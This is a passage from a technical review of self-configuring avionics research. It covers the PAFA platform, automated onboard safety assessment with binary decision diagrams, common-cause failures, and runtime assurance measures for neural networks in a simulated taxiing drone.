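The planner continuously updates one copy of the model and passes a second copy to the authority when it proposes a new arrangement. Low-DAL software therefore supplies information to a DAL A assessment, and the authority must cope with errors in that information. A signature can confirm which computer is present but cannot reveal that someone entered the wrong failure rate for that type of computer years earlier.

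The software that stores and reads the model must also meet DAL A. The Open Avionics Architecture Model has about 190 classes, each describing a kind of object, such as a device, a task or a connection. Existing software for such models usually uses languages like Java or Python, which Annighoefer and colleagues consider incompatible with aircraft certification. Engineers could instead write or generate C or Ada code for all the classes, but no qualified code generator was available. Without one, they would have to qualify a large body of code by hand and repeat the work after every change to the model.

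The group proposes a smaller program with none of the 190 classes. It would implement only the basic concepts, usually fewer than 10, from which people define classes. Descriptions of devices and tasks would become data that the program interprets. Engineers could then qualify the program once and add new kinds of devices without changing its code.

This reduces the amount of code but shifts some of the difficulty to the data. Annighoefer and colleagues did not yet know what restrictions or proofs the models would need to keep the results trustworthy. They would also have to remove features that make processing time unpredictable, such as unlimited recursion. The group has continued to work on the question. Verlag Dr. Hut's list of the institute's dissertations, *Institutsreihe ILS*, includes one by Vanessa Tietz (2024) on a modelling language and its certifiable implementation. "Certifiable"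 describes an aim, and an authority would still have to accept the software as part of a particular aircraft.

In the PAFA demonstrator, devices regularly announce their presence and send a description of their abilities when asked. The seminar abstract *CRUD Commands for PAFA Network Communication* says these descriptions lack information that newer projects need, and proposes that devices exchange data with the model through four general commands: create, read, update and delete. This is more flexible, but it could create security threats and safety problems unless another layer of software checks the commands.

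### What the group has built

The group's most visible demonstrator of self-configuration is an octocopter, a drone with eight rotors, which it uses with a test bench. forschung leben also describes a self-configuring aircraft cabin in the laboratory, which Annighoefer said already worked quite well. The article gives no measurements for either. It describes complete self-configuration, with a system able to prove that it is in a safe state, as a distant goal.

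The forerunner still needed some manual configuration because many aircraft peripherals have no electronics for describing themselves. The University of Stuttgart's *Publications* lists three papers on this problem by Luettig, Annighoefer and colleagues. The 2021 paper used neural networks to identify peripherals wired to the avionics. The 2022 paper presented ADIMA, a system that configures itself by detecting its peripherals and distributes tasks among its computers. The 2023 paper used autoencoders to find aged, faulty and unknown peripherals. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, so a poor reproduction can indicate an input unlike the training data.

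In a platform like PAFA, such a network would add a learned component to the assessment itself. If it mistook one type of sensor for another, the authority might calculate correctly from the wrong failure rate. An ordinary wired sensor cannot supply a digital signature to confirm its type. Engineers would therefore need either a conventional check of the network's answer or a justified error rate for it, and justifying an error rate for a learned component is an unsolved problem. The risk is smaller if the network only helps a technician during installation, because a person can confirm the result before flight.

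The group has also worked on the operating software. Schulz, who helped write the 2021 design, and Annighoefer examined whether a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, could adapt its partitions and still meet deadlines. Schulz's later dissertation, *A reconfigurable framework for safety-critical and self-reconfiguring avionic systems* (2025), addresses the need for a platform that combines reconfiguration with safety, a need the forerunner's operating system could not meet.

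*Adaptive Avionics System for Multi-agent Computing Resource Sharing under Failures*, presented by Tamaoki, Khamvilai and colleagues at the EuroGNC conference in 2024, gives the most detailed account of PAFA in flight. The test used a six-rotor drone in the United States. A small computer on the drone commanded it to climb to 4 feet and descend to 2 feet in turn. A laptop on the ground monitored that computer over Wi-Fi, ready to take over. A separate flight controller kept the drone stable throughout, and a safety pilot could intervene.

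The onboard computer sent the laptop a counter that increased with each cycle. Without it, a sender that had stopped could have appeared to be still running, because the receiving software kept passing on the last message in its memory. During the flight, the team deliberately stopped the program on the drone. The counter stopped changing, and the laptop requested a new configuration. The drone held its height until the laptop took over the commands, then resumed its climbs and descents.

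The takeover lasted nearly nine seconds. The team had slowed the system to one cycle per second to follow its behaviour, although it could run more than 100 times faster. Most of the delay therefore came from the set-up and the simple timeout used to detect the failure. Even so, nine seconds would be far too long for a flight-control loop that repeats every few milliseconds. Tamaoki and colleagues propose running several copies of such a function from the start, so that it continues during the reconfiguration.

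A slow reconfiguration can still be useful when a spare copy is running. Suppose a function runs on two computers, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. After one fails, the chance that the other fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁵. If the platform starts a new copy after nine seconds, the function depends on a single computer for only those nine seconds, and the chance that this computer fails in that time is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the new copy works.

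The drone did not assess its own change. For safety, the team used two configurations prescribed and tested beforehand, because PAFA had no operational virtual qualification authority. The planning software existed only as an experimental Python version, and the part used in the test only sent out the prepared configurations. The software ran on another computer on the drone, whose failure would have prevented the recovery. After the laptop took over, no other device monitored it.

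The flight supports the limited claim that PAFA can detect a stopped program and switch to a prepared arrangement while a drone is in the air. With a laboratory prototype, engineers can establish that such mechanisms work together, measure how long they take and find design mistakes cheaply. The forerunner's tests were informative in this way because the team could work through a finite list of single faults. Neither laboratory runs nor flying hours can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and laboratory runs also cannot establish a DAL or reveal every hazard missing from the model. A revealing laboratory experiment for PAFA, which the 2024 flight could not include, would be to give a working authority many faulty plans and count how many it released.

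### Preparing every arrangement in advance

The main alternative to onboard assessment, which the drone test used, is for engineers to qualify a set of arrangements on the ground and let the aircraft choose among them. Annighoefer and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but object that it restricts what the platform can do on its own.

The restriction may be less severe than it looks, because engineers need to qualify only one good arrangement for each situation they want to cover, not every possible way of placing the programs. With 50 computers, there is one situation in which all of them work, 50 in which one has failed and 1,225 in which two have failed. That makes 1,276 arrangements, which software could generate and check on the ground, with people investigating any strange results. Three failures would add another 19,600. Different flight phases multiply these numbers,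 but engineers know the phases in advance.

This approach avoids building fault trees in flight. The onboard software would still need accurate information to recognise the situation and a safe way to switch all the computers together. Its weakness is any situation that nobody included, such as an unusual combination of network faults or a device that an airline installed later. After an upgrade, engineers would have to generate and qualify the set again.

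The case for a virtual qualification authority therefore depends on how often aircraft meet situations outside the prepared set. The group estimates that hardware failures occur about once in 10,000 hours, and most should be simple enough to anticipate. Upgrades are more varied, but they happen on the ground, where people have time to review an assessment. For a conventional airliner, prepared arrangements might provide much of the benefit with far less new software at DAL A. The authority would have a clearer advantage on aircraft whose equipment changes often, or in groups of drones that share their computers.

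### No published verdict, and a move to the cabin

The project behind the 2021 design, PAFA-ONE, ran from July 2020 to November 2024 with funding from the German government. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Plug&Fly Avionics*, its goal was a working and potentially qualifiable laboratory system. An approval authority was to follow the development and evaluate the final result, and the 2021 paper names EASA as the project's partner. The institute's publication list, which continues into 2026, contains neither a final report on PAFA-ONE nor an evaluation by EASA, though either may exist elsewhere or be unpublished. Without either document, there is no public basis for saying whether EASA accepted or rejected the virtual qualification authority.

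The group has continued to work on reconfiguration, with a narrower application. In 2025, Homolya, Kühn and colleagues extended the concept to a demonstrator for passenger cabins in *Automatic Configuration and In-Mission Re-Configuration in Avionics Systems*. They see a use for automatic configuration in the connections between the cabin and the rest of the aircraft, for example to monitor equipment condition, but they do not intend to reconfigure safety-critical flight controls.

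Cabins suit the method because airlines change them often. The paper describes how a platform might handle four cases: adding a module such as a passenger service unit, redirecting data after a network switch fails, installing a software update and replacing a light. It reports no measurements. Mistakes in the cabin usually have smaller consequences than mistakes in flight control, although Homolya and colleagues note that cabin systems can require up to DAL B. The choice of cabins also fits Annighoefer's expectation in 2022 that self-configuration would enter service in uncritical areas and spread only after people trusted it.

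Unlike the 2021 design, the proposed architecture has a central configuration manager that both generates and validates the configurations. Software on each device applies the changes and checks the result. A fail-safe mechanism verifies the steps and can return to a predefined configuration. The paper does not describe a separate DAL A authority that treats the planner's output as untrusted. For a cabin light, a reliable way back to the previous configuration may be enough. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, a single error in the manager could both produce a dangerous configuration and let it pass validation.

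Other work at the institute concerns the transition between configurations. The University of Stuttgart's *Doctoral Seminar 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes talks on reconfiguring avionics in gradual steps and on finding a sequence of safe states through which a network can pass. Even if engineers have qualified both the old and the new configuration, an aircraft whose computers switch at different times may briefly run a mixture that nobody has assessed.

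## Computing a safety assessment on board

Before the virtual qualification authority releases an arrangement of programs, it must calculate how likely that arrangement is to cause a dangerous failure. Engineers on the ground usually do this by drawing a fault tree for each failure condition. The work takes time and expertise, and a small change to the design can make a tree wrong. Brunner developed an automatic method for PAFA, which imitates, on board the aircraft, the development process of ARP4754A and the safety assessment methods of ARP4761.

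The result depends mainly on how the platform arranges its redundancy. Annighoefer and colleagues put the failure rate of realistic aircraft hardware at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Better components cannot reduce the rate that much, so the function has to keep working when any one component fails.

### A quick plan and a more detailed check

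Brunner divides the work into two stages. In the first, the platform takes the developer's specification of a function and looks for a redundant design using constraint programming, in which people state the rules a solution must satisfy and a general-purpose solver searches for one. A rule might require two copies to run on different computers, or keep the programs on a computer within its memory.

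The second stage is a more detailed safety assessment, which a configuration must pass before the platform accepts it. The planner can therefore use simplified safety rules, since the later assessment should find any unsafe plan that those rules allow. However, both stages start from the same specification, so a requirement that the developer forgot would be missing from both.

### How each block fails

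The assessment starts from failure propagation models. Such a model describes what can go wrong with the output of a block, and which internal failures or faulty inputs would cause it. For the program that reads airport signs, a simple version could look like this:

| Failure of the output | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| No text | The computer stops, or no image arrives |
| Wrong text | The computer corrupts the calculation, or the image is wrong |

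Engineers can write these rules once, when they qualify the block. The rules refer to "the computer" rather than a particular machine, so they remain valid wherever the platform runs the program. A more detailed model might also distinguish failures the platform detects from those it does not.

Missing and wrong outputs have to be assessed separately because protection against one can make the other more likely. Suppose that two copies of the text reader each produce a wrong text with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in an hour, and a comparator passes the text on only if both copies agree. If the errors are independent, the probability that both copies are wrong is 10⁻¹⁰, and the comparator would pass on a wrong text only if both made the same error. But a single wrong copy is enough to stop the output, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The arrangement would meet the catastrophic limit of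 10⁻⁹ for wrong text, but would miss the limit of 10⁻⁵ for missing text if that were a major failure condition. The software therefore has to repeat the assessment for every failure condition of every function.

### Composing the models for a proposed configuration

When the planner proposes a configuration, the software combines the models of all the blocks involved. It takes the computers and connections from the proposed schedule and routing table, and their failure modes and rates from the platform model. It then substitutes these devices into the general rules and connects each model's output to the next model's input.

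The result is one logical formula for each failure condition, written in terms of elementary failures such as "computer 7 stops". Each elementary failure has a probability. If a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.

If the planner later moves a copy to another computer, the propagation models stay the same and only the devices in the formula change. The method therefore suits a platform that rearranges qualified blocks.

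### Two replicas on one power supply

A small example shows why the models must be composed correctly. The loss of a flight-control function would be catastrophic, so its probability is limited to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Two replicas of the function, A and B, run on separate computers, and the function continues as long as one of them works. Each replica fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight. Both draw power from the same supply, S, which fails with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

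An assessment that looked at the replicas separately would find that each one stops if it fails itself or if its supply fails:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ − 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

It would then multiply the two results:

(1.01 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about a tenth of the limit, so the configuration would pass. But the multiplication is valid only if the replicas fail independently, and these two stop together when the supply fails. If each letter stands for the failure of that item, the function fails under this condition:

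(A or S) and (B or S) = S or (A and B)

The exact probability is therefore:

10⁻⁷ + (1 − 10⁻⁷) × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁷

This is about a hundred times the limit, so the configuration fails. The first result was nearly a thousand times too low. It would have been correct if each replica had its own supply, so the planner can repair the arrangement by separating the supplies. Adding a third replica on the same supply would hardly change the result, because the supply alone contributes 10⁻⁷.

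### The binary decision diagram

For a whole aircraft the formulas are much longer, and the same computer, switch or supply may appear in them many times. Brunner's method compiles the propagation models into a binary decision diagram (BDD), which represents a logical formula as a series of yes-or-no questions. For the two replicas, the diagram has three questions:

```
Has supply S failed?
 ├─ yes ──> function lost
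 └─ no ───> Has replica A failed?
             ├─ no ───> function available
             └─ yes ──> Has replica B failed?
                         ├─ yes ──> function lost
                         └─ no ───> function available
```

The questions come in the same order on every path, and each item comes up at most once per path. The software keeps the diagram small by merging identical parts and leaving out any question whose two answers lead to the same place. The supply, which appears twice in the original formula (once for each replica), appears only once in the diagram, at the top, where a "yes" leads directly to the loss of the function.

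To calculate the probability, the software starts at the bottom and applies the same rule to each question. If the item fails with probability p, then:

P(loss) = p × P(loss if the item has failed) + (1 − p) × P(loss if it works)

At replica B, the result is 10⁻⁵. At replica A, it is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, because the function is safe if A works. At the supply, it is 10⁻⁷ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁷) × 10⁻¹⁰, which rounds to 1.001 × 10⁻⁷. Each question needs one such calculation, so this step is fast once the diagram exists.

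A simpler method would also have found the problem. Engineers often list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the condition, and add up their probabilities. Here the cut sets are S alone and A together with B, and their probabilities also add up to about 1.001 × 10⁻⁷. The sum counts some cases more than once, so it can be slightly too high and cause an arrangement that only just meets the requirement to be rejected. A BDD avoids this error. Both methods find the problem only if the shared supply is represented as one item.

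The software can also easily use the diagram to apply the rule against single failures. It marks one item as failed and the rest as working, follows the answers through the diagram, and repeats this for each item. With the supply marked as failed, it immediately reaches "function lost", so the configuration would be unacceptable for a catastrophic condition even if the supply failed only once in 10¹² hours.

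### Which number to compare with the limit

The result of the comparison depends on how long the aircraft flies. Suppose each replica now has its own supply. On a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. On a ten-hour flight, each replica has ten times as long to fail, so the probability of losing both before landing is about 1.02 × 10⁻⁸. That averages 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, slightly over the limit. Starting a new replica soon after the first failure would reduce this figure.

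If replica A stops in flight, the software can mark it as failed and recalculate. The probability of losing the function in the next hour is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the limit. This is true with shared or separate supplies, because either way the function now depends on B and one supply. The aircraft with separate supplies may still comply with the rules, because the limit applies to the average over all flights, and nothing fails on most of them.

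If the authority applied 10⁻⁹ to the rest of a flight after a failure, it would reject every arrangement that relies on a single remaining copy. If it used only the average, it might accept an arrangement much worse than another still available. Which limits apply in degraded operation is an open question, and answering it therefore includes deciding how to use both figures.

### A fault tree for people to read

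A BDD for a large system is hard to follow. Brunner therefore converts the diagrams back into structured fault trees, so that human operators can understand the result and monitor the platform. For the two replicas, the tree would show "function lost" at the top and two causes below it, "the supply fails" and "both replicas fail", so an operator could see at once why the authority had refused the arrangement.

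Annighoefer and colleagues point out that formal methods are acceptable on the ground as long as people can review their results. Nobody could do so during a reconfiguration, so the software that produces the tree would still have to be qualified under DO-330, the RTCA standard for software tools, even though the tree is readable. The tree would be most useful afterwards, when an investigator could compare it with the real aircraft and notice, for example, that it omits a cooling fan on which both computers rely.

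Brunner's published summary gives no run times or model sizes. The mathematics is well established, and in 2021 Annighoefer and colleagues already considered the automatic generation of safety documents well understood. They thought the remaining task was to find algorithms small and predictable enough to run on board. A convincing test would measure the longest time the assessment takes on an aircraft computer, for a platform as large as the airliner the group had in mind.

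### Certificates and evidence from operation

Researchers outside aviation have moved smaller parts of the assessment into operation. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) covers systems that connect to partners unknown to their designers, such as cars that coordinate at a crossroads. Trapp reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, prohibits dynamic reconfiguration, even to move software away from faulty hardware. He proposes matching each activity in operation with its counterpart in development and giving it comparable assurance. Reconfiguration corresponds to configuring a product, whereas more flexible adaptation corresponds to modifying the design. For such an adaptation, the system would also have to analyse the effects of the change and reverify the modified parts.

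Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), part of Trapp's framework, require little computation in operation because engineers write a certificate for each system in advance. The certificate contains the safety guarantees the system can offer, the demands it makes on other systems, and the evidence it needs from operation. Rules link these parts, so when systems connect, they can compute which guarantees hold for the combination. In the taxiing example, a text reader might guarantee an answer within half a second if the camera guarantees a recent image and a sensor confirms that the lens is clear.

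This requires much less computation than building a new fault tree, but it is less suited to finding shared causes. Replicas A and B could each demand a supply that fails with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷, and the shared supply would satisfy both demands. To prevent this, engineers would have to include a demand for separate supplies and give some part of the system the information to check it. Trapp stresses that connecting safe systems does not necessarily produce a safe combination. His open systems also have no central component with information about the whole system, whereas PAFA has a platform model that could record the shared supply.

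In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues (2019) combine a safety analysis prepared in advance with evidence collected during operation, so that the system can recommend actions that keep it as close as possible to its safe states. They illustrate the concept with an abstract platoon, a group of vehicles that travel together and share information, but this example does not measure how well the recommendations work on real vehicles.

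*A runtime risk assessment concept* describes a similar method, which also combines design-stage analysis with monitoring. It ranks the possible configurations by risk and activates the least risky one. A ranking helps when every option is degraded, but it does not establish that the best option is acceptable. If every available configuration used the shared supply, the method could select the least risky one even though its failure probability was a hundred times the limit.

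Another group of methods gives each system a Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable description of its safety and reliability. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues use these descriptions to build monitors that run during operation. SafeDrones, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists among its references, applies an executable version to drones. Engineers prepare the dependability model beforehand, and the software evaluates the drone's reliability in real time. Like the recalculation after replica A has failed, this type of method estimates the current risk to a particular aircraft. Such an estimate could help determine whether a drone should continue, but it does not show that a new configuration meets certification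 requirements.

### Searching for dangerous combinations of faults

*Runtime Model-Based Safety Analysis of Self-Organizing Systems with S#* (Habermaier, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2015) proposes doing much more of the analysis in operation. Engineers use S#, a framework from the University of Augsburg, to write a program that models the system, its physical surroundings and its possible faults. A model checker then explores the states that the model can reach and finds the minimal cut sets for each hazard.

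The exact definition is useful because it includes the order of events. Let S be the model of the system, Δ the set of all its faults and H the hazard. A combination of faults Γ is a cut set if:

S ⊨ only_Δ(Γ) EU H

EU means that in at least one possible course of events, the condition on the left holds until the one on the right occurs. Here, this means the hazard can occur without any fault outside Γ occurring first. Γ is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough for the hazard to occur.

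The test case is a production cell with three robots and two carts. The robots drill a hole in a workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it, and the carts carry the workpiece between them. If a tool breaks, a controller can give the task to another robot and change the routes. If a cart takes the workpiece directly from the first robot to the third, the third robot uses its screwdriver with no screw in place and may scratch the workpiece, so this one fault is a minimal cut set for damage.

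The computation needed for the search grows quickly with the number of faults. With n faults there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, and keeping track of which faults have occurred can also multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. For 20 faults, each factor is about a million. Habermaier and colleagues therefore sort the faults by hand before operation into tolerable ones, which reconfiguration can compensate for, such as a broken tool, and intolerable ones, which it cannot, such as a sensor that fails to detect a workpiece.

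After each reconfiguration, S# would recalculate which combinations of tolerable faults leave no valid configuration (the cut sets). It saves time by assuming that the faults are present from the start. If both screwdrivers are broken, it does not matter which one broke first. S# can also skip any combination that contains a known cut set, since that must be a cut set too, and any subset of a combination already found harmless. A separate analysis covers the intolerable faults and treats every way reconfiguration could fail as one general fault.

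Habermaier and colleagues examined two hazards, a damaged workpiece and one the cell never finishes. Every minimal cut set they found consisted of a single fault. A failed reconfiguration could leave a workpiece unfinished but was not among the causes of damage, so the cell's ability to reorganise itself did not protect against damage. If these hazards were catastrophic conditions on an aircraft, the rule against single failures would exclude the design.

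S# could complement Brunner's method. A BDD gives the probability that the proposed arrangement will fail, while the S# analysis identifies which further faults would leave the system without a valid arrangement. An aircraft could use that information to request maintenance while it still had a valid arrangement. But S# gives no probabilities in this analysis, and Habermaier and colleagues had not systematically measured how much time their simplifications saved. Engineers also had to build the reduced model by hand.

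The analysis also assumes that the controller produces either a valid configuration or none. Habermaier and colleagues rely on an earlier formal proof of the program that checks the controller's results, and they set the model checker to ignore invalid configurations. PAFA could not assume this about its planner, because the virtual qualification authority is supposed to find the planner's mistakes.

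### Wrong rates and missing connections

An exact calculation can give a badly wrong result if its inputs are wrong. With separate supplies, the calculated probability for the two replicas is about a tenth of the limit. Because this probability depends on the square of the failure rate, the margin disappears if the replicas fail just over three times as often as modelled. If they fail ten times as often, the true probability is about 10⁻⁸, but the software still calculates 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰.

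Engineers can at least check the failure rates of hardware. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a computer fails less than once in 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 hours without a failure. This is feasible, because a hundred computers could run for 3,000 hours each. The platform could also use the upper end of the estimated range instead of the average. It would then reject some good arrangements but be less likely to accept a bad one.

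A missing connection is harder to find. Suppose the platform model lists two supplies but omits the cable that feeds both. The supplies would be independent in the BDD, which would again give 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation would be exact and the fault tree readable, but neither would include the cable. The trial run of the new configuration would not reveal the omission either, because the cable works during the trial.

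The model may also omit a way a block can fail. If software keeps repeating an old message, as in the 2024 drone test, its output is neither missing nor obviously wrong, so a model that covered only those two failures would not predict the effect. The risk increases when suppliers describe their blocks separately, because one may assume that a failed block sends nothing while another allows for it repeating an old value.

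Lisagor (2010) concluded that existing techniques for this kind of modelling could not deal adequately with large and complex safety-critical systems without modification. He proposed extensions for systems that reconfigure themselves and for combining independently defined models. A platform like PAFA has to handle both situations. His extensions let engineers model such systems, but the engineers still have to know which connections exist.

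Engineers could find some of the missing connections by introducing faults one at a time, as in the tests of PAFA's forerunner, in each supply, cable and switch on a test bench, and comparing the functions that stop with those the model predicts. Any difference would reveal an error. The method would be less effective for combinations of faults, because there are too many to test, and for connections that exist only in the finished aircraft.

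### Fire, shared design errors and other common causes

A single event can disable several unconnected devices. A fire in an equipment bay, water, or debris from an engine could destroy both computers. ARP4761 includes separate analyses for such common causes. In 2021, Annighoefer and colleagues wrote that external events and automatic common cause analysis still had to be added to the platform, which they described as minor work.

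That is plausible for causes that engineers have already identified. The platform model records where each device is, so the software could add "fire in bay 2" to the diagram as an event that disables everything there. If such a fire had a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the failure probability of two replicas in that bay would be ten times the limit. A rule against placing both replicas in the same bay would be simpler and would not require a reliable estimate of how often fires occur.

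Unidentified causes are a more serious problem because even rare ones can push the failure rate over the limit. If a fraction β of the replicas' failures has a cause that disables both, these failures alone contribute β × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If β is 1 per cent, they contribute 10⁻⁷, as much as the shared supply. The total stays below 10⁻⁹ only if fewer than about one failure in 11,000 has a shared cause. Records of individual failures could hardly demonstrate such a low fraction.

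The diagram cannot represent shared design errors. If both replicas run the same program, a mistake in it will affect both when they receive the same input, and adding more copies does not help. Such a mistake also has no failure rate to enter in the diagram. The authority could check that the blocks have the required DAL, or that two copies come from different developers where the specification requires it, but these checks apply rules and do not produce probabilities. The errors of a learned component raise the same problem.

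### Growth in computing time

The time needed to build a BDD can increase much faster than the number of devices, and it depends heavily on the order in which the diagram tests them. Take a function that depends on 20 blocks, each with two replicas, and fails if both replicas of any block fail. If the diagram tests the two replicas of each block together, it has 42 nodes, including the two for the final outcomes. If it tests the first replica of every block and then all the second replicas, it has 2²¹ nodes, or about 2.1 million, because it has to keep track of every combination of failures among the first replicas. Both diagrams represent the same formula and give the same probability.

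Finding the best order is difficult, and for some formulas no order gives a small diagram. In flight, the software could try an order that usually works well, such as one that keeps replicas together, and reject the configuration if the diagram exceeds a fixed size. This would limit memory and time. However, the platform would reject some safe configurations only because they were too complicated to assess.

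A fixed size limit would also make the software easier to qualify. Programs that build BDDs commonly allocate memory as the diagram grows and use recursion, and developers usually avoid both in critical avionics. Engineers could reserve memory for the node table in advance, and the depth of the recursion cannot exceed the number of different elementary failures. They would still have to show that the program meets its deadline in the worst case the limit allows.

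Habermaier and colleagues suggest further ways to save time. The software could reuse cut sets from the previous configuration, or calculate those for the most likely next configurations before anything fails. Another approach derives a general formula at the design stage, so that the system only has to insert the current values. They consider it an open question whether this works when the structure of a system changes greatly. Structural changes are normal in PAFA, where each new placement can change which computers and supplies the replicas share, so the platform would often need a new formula as well as new values.

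## Simulation studies of confidence in learned components

An onboard fault tree needs a probability for every elementary failure. Service records can supply one for hardware, but a frozen neural network does not wear out. It normally gives the same output for the same image, so its error rate depends on which images it receives.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in simulated images of a landing approach. It made an error on about 20 per cent of 2,212 test images, and on 82 per cent of the same images after the team added strong noise. They counted a prediction as an error if its rectangle overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent. That standard is strict, but the noise still raised the error rate of an unchanged network fourfold. An aircraft in service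 would meet an unknown mixture of clean and degraded images, so neither error rate could be used in a fault tree.

Many errors are also harmless, such as a network's estimate that places a taxiing aircraft 10 centimetres too far to the left. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) defines an error as the difference between a learned component's output and the correct value. An error becomes a failure when, for example, it exceeds a specified bound. A fault tree would need the rate at which new images produce errors that are large enough and last long enough to do harm. Researchers have instead tried to estimate, while the system runs, how likely it is to be behaving acceptably. They have tested these estimates mostly in simulation.

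### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera on its wing to follow a runway's centreline. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters estimates the cross-track error (CTE) and heading error from each image. CTE is the horizontal distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, and heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

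The first step is to choose an assurance property, a precise statement about the system. Here it is that the nose wheel stays less than 2 metres from the centreline. The aircraft cannot observe its true CTE directly, so Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability that the property holds, given everything the system has observed. They call this probability the assurance measure:

Pr(|true CTE| < 2 m | observations so far)

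The assurance measure comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another and change over time. The network divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of them inside the 2-metre limit, and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. At every step, it predicts the new position from the previous one and from the estimates that the controller acted on, then corrects the prediction with the new camera image. A separate detector flags images unlike the training data, and the network relies less on those. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals.

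As a simplified example of how an image changes the assurance measure, suppose the prediction gives a 10 per cent chance that the aircraft is outside the limit, and the new image is three times as likely if the aircraft is outside the limit as if it is inside. The image raises the odds of being outside from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent, so the assurance measure falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

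Asaadi and colleagues trained 280 decision trees on runway images with known positions to convert each image into probabilities. Their 2019 paper used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a range of likely errors for each image, but this requires too much computation for images. The assurance measure therefore depends on a second learned component, the trees, trained on images from the same simulated environments as the network. If the network and the trees both misread a faded centreline, the measure could be high while the aircraft was off course.

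All the data came from a commercial flight simulator, in clear and overcast weather between 07:30 and 14:00. About 37,000 images went into the model. The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds, a horizon based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit. Asaadi and colleagues agreed with their industrial partners to treat the property as violated once the probability of being outside the limit reached 30 per cent, a threshold that balanced the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

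They then compared the model with the network's own position estimates, in environments that they had not used to develop either.

| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations recognised (network / model) | Acceptable positions recognised (network / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
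| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

The method's strongest result came from the overcast test at 12:15. The network, which had never trained under clouds, missed 99 per cent of the violations, while the model recognised 99 per cent of them. But the model also raised a false alarm for one acceptable position in five, and in clear weather at 11:45 it missed one violation in five. Even the perfect scores do not show that the model never misses a violation. If a model recognised all of 300 independent violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

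The threshold has a less obvious weakness when the observations are unlike the data behind the model. The model then tends to assign equal probabilities to all nine intervals, which Asaadi and colleagues regard as an advantage because equal probabilities express uncertainty. But only two of the nine intervals lie outside the limit, so equal probabilities mean a 22 per cent chance of being outside. This is below the 30 per cent threshold, so the aircraft would continue even though the model had no information about its position. Engineers could correct this with a lower threshold, or with a rule that stops the aircraft whenever the probabilities are nearly equal.

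### An assurance case with evidence from operation

An assurance measure is meant to be part of a dynamic assurance case, in which engineers or software update the evidence while the system is in service. Developers usually write the argument before deployment, based on assumptions about the system's behaviour and surroundings. Asaadi and colleagues point out that online learning can invalidate an argument that an authority has already accepted.

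They divide the updating between people and software. The written argument is meant to convince people, so people would revise it at defined points between missions. During a mission, software needs a number it can act on. In the taxiing study, the assurance measure led to a command to continue, slow down or stop, and a display showed it to the safety crew.

The assurance properties connect the two parts because each corresponds to a claim in the argument. A claim that the aircraft stays on the runway might rest on a claim that it stays within 2 metres of the centreline, which in turn might rest on a claim about the camera network's accuracy. The claim about the network is not enough, because an aircraft with an accurate position estimate can still drift if its controller responds badly. The 2020 study therefore measures the behaviour of the whole system, whereas the 2019 paper concerned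 only the network.

If the measure repeatedly dropped under overcast skies, engineers could restrict the claim to clear weather after the mission, until they had retrained the network. Asaadi and colleagues demonstrated the measure but left revising the argument in this way to future work.

The measure also does not supply the missing entry in the fault tree, because it describes one aircraft over the next two seconds, given its latest images, while the fault tree needs an average over all flights. In one test scenario, the model estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that the aircraft was within the limit. Such an estimate can be useful for deciding whether to stop, but it cannot support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, let alone 10⁻⁹.

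### Recognising unfamiliar images

The taxiing model needs a detector for images unlike its training data (out-of-distribution images). Conformal anomaly detection can be used to build one with a known rate of false alarms. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) adapted this method to camera images from a moving vehicle.

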